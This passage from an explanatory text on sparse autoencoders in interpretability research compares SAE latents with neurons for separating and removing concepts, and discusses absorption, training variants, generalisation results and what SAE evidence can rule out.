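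Latents also allowed more selective changes to the model when the researchers tried to remove one concept and leave others intact. When they reduced activations only in the range typical of that concept, latents gave better results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the activations to zero, latents did better in only 19 of 40. So even SAE latents mixed concepts enough for the method of removal to matter.

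Fereidouni and colleagues also found that latent activations separated concepts better than neuron activations did. Part of this advantage may come from sparsity alone, because their measure gives the highest score to any unit that is active for only one concept. A latent that rarely activates can get this score without representing the concept.

Better training methods address some of the problems. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs trained with a recent method reached roughly the right number of active latents over a wide range of penalties. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Hedging is worse in those small groups, but giving them less weight in training improved several test scores. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a method to make latents better and more stable.

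Results on new data are mixed. Removing latents that a person considers irrelevant can make a network more accurate when a misleading correlation disappears, as happened with the classifier for professors and nurses. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that latents for whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions. On familiar kinds, the latents did worse than probes trained directly on the activations.

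### Which explanations an SAE can exclude

If an SAE has one latent that activates only for circles and another that activates only for squares, the layer must contain information that distinguishes the two shapes. The researcher can then reject the idea that the layer represents only "circle or square", which neuron 1 of the pentagon didn't allow. The layer may still represent a property the shapes share, because absorption can divide such a property between the two latents. The researcher also can't conclude from these latents that later layers use the difference. The survey by Shi and colleagues similarly treats evidence that a feature is present as support for a weaker claim than evidence that the network uses it.

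A single latent for both shapes is harder to interpret because it could represent a shared property, a shortcut, or two separate features that the SAE merged. Training several SAEs on images in which the shapes often appear separately would make a merger less likely, particularly if the latent keeps appearing across the SAEs and the reconstruction error stays low for each shape alone.

An SAE can't rule out a shortcut, because it learns to reconstruct activations whether or not they lead to correct answers. A latent for dark borders could be just as sparse, stable and easy to describe as one for quarter-turn symmetry. Researchers no longer have to choose images to find a direction, but they usually still interpret it from the examples that activate it most, so test-set artefacts remain possible.

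If the SAE separates circles from squares, packing and an initialisation accident could both explain why the shapes shared a neuron. Packing requires more features than the layer has dimensions, but counting latents doesn't reliably test for this because the count depends heavily on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of the same model, which had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million latents, excluding dead ones.
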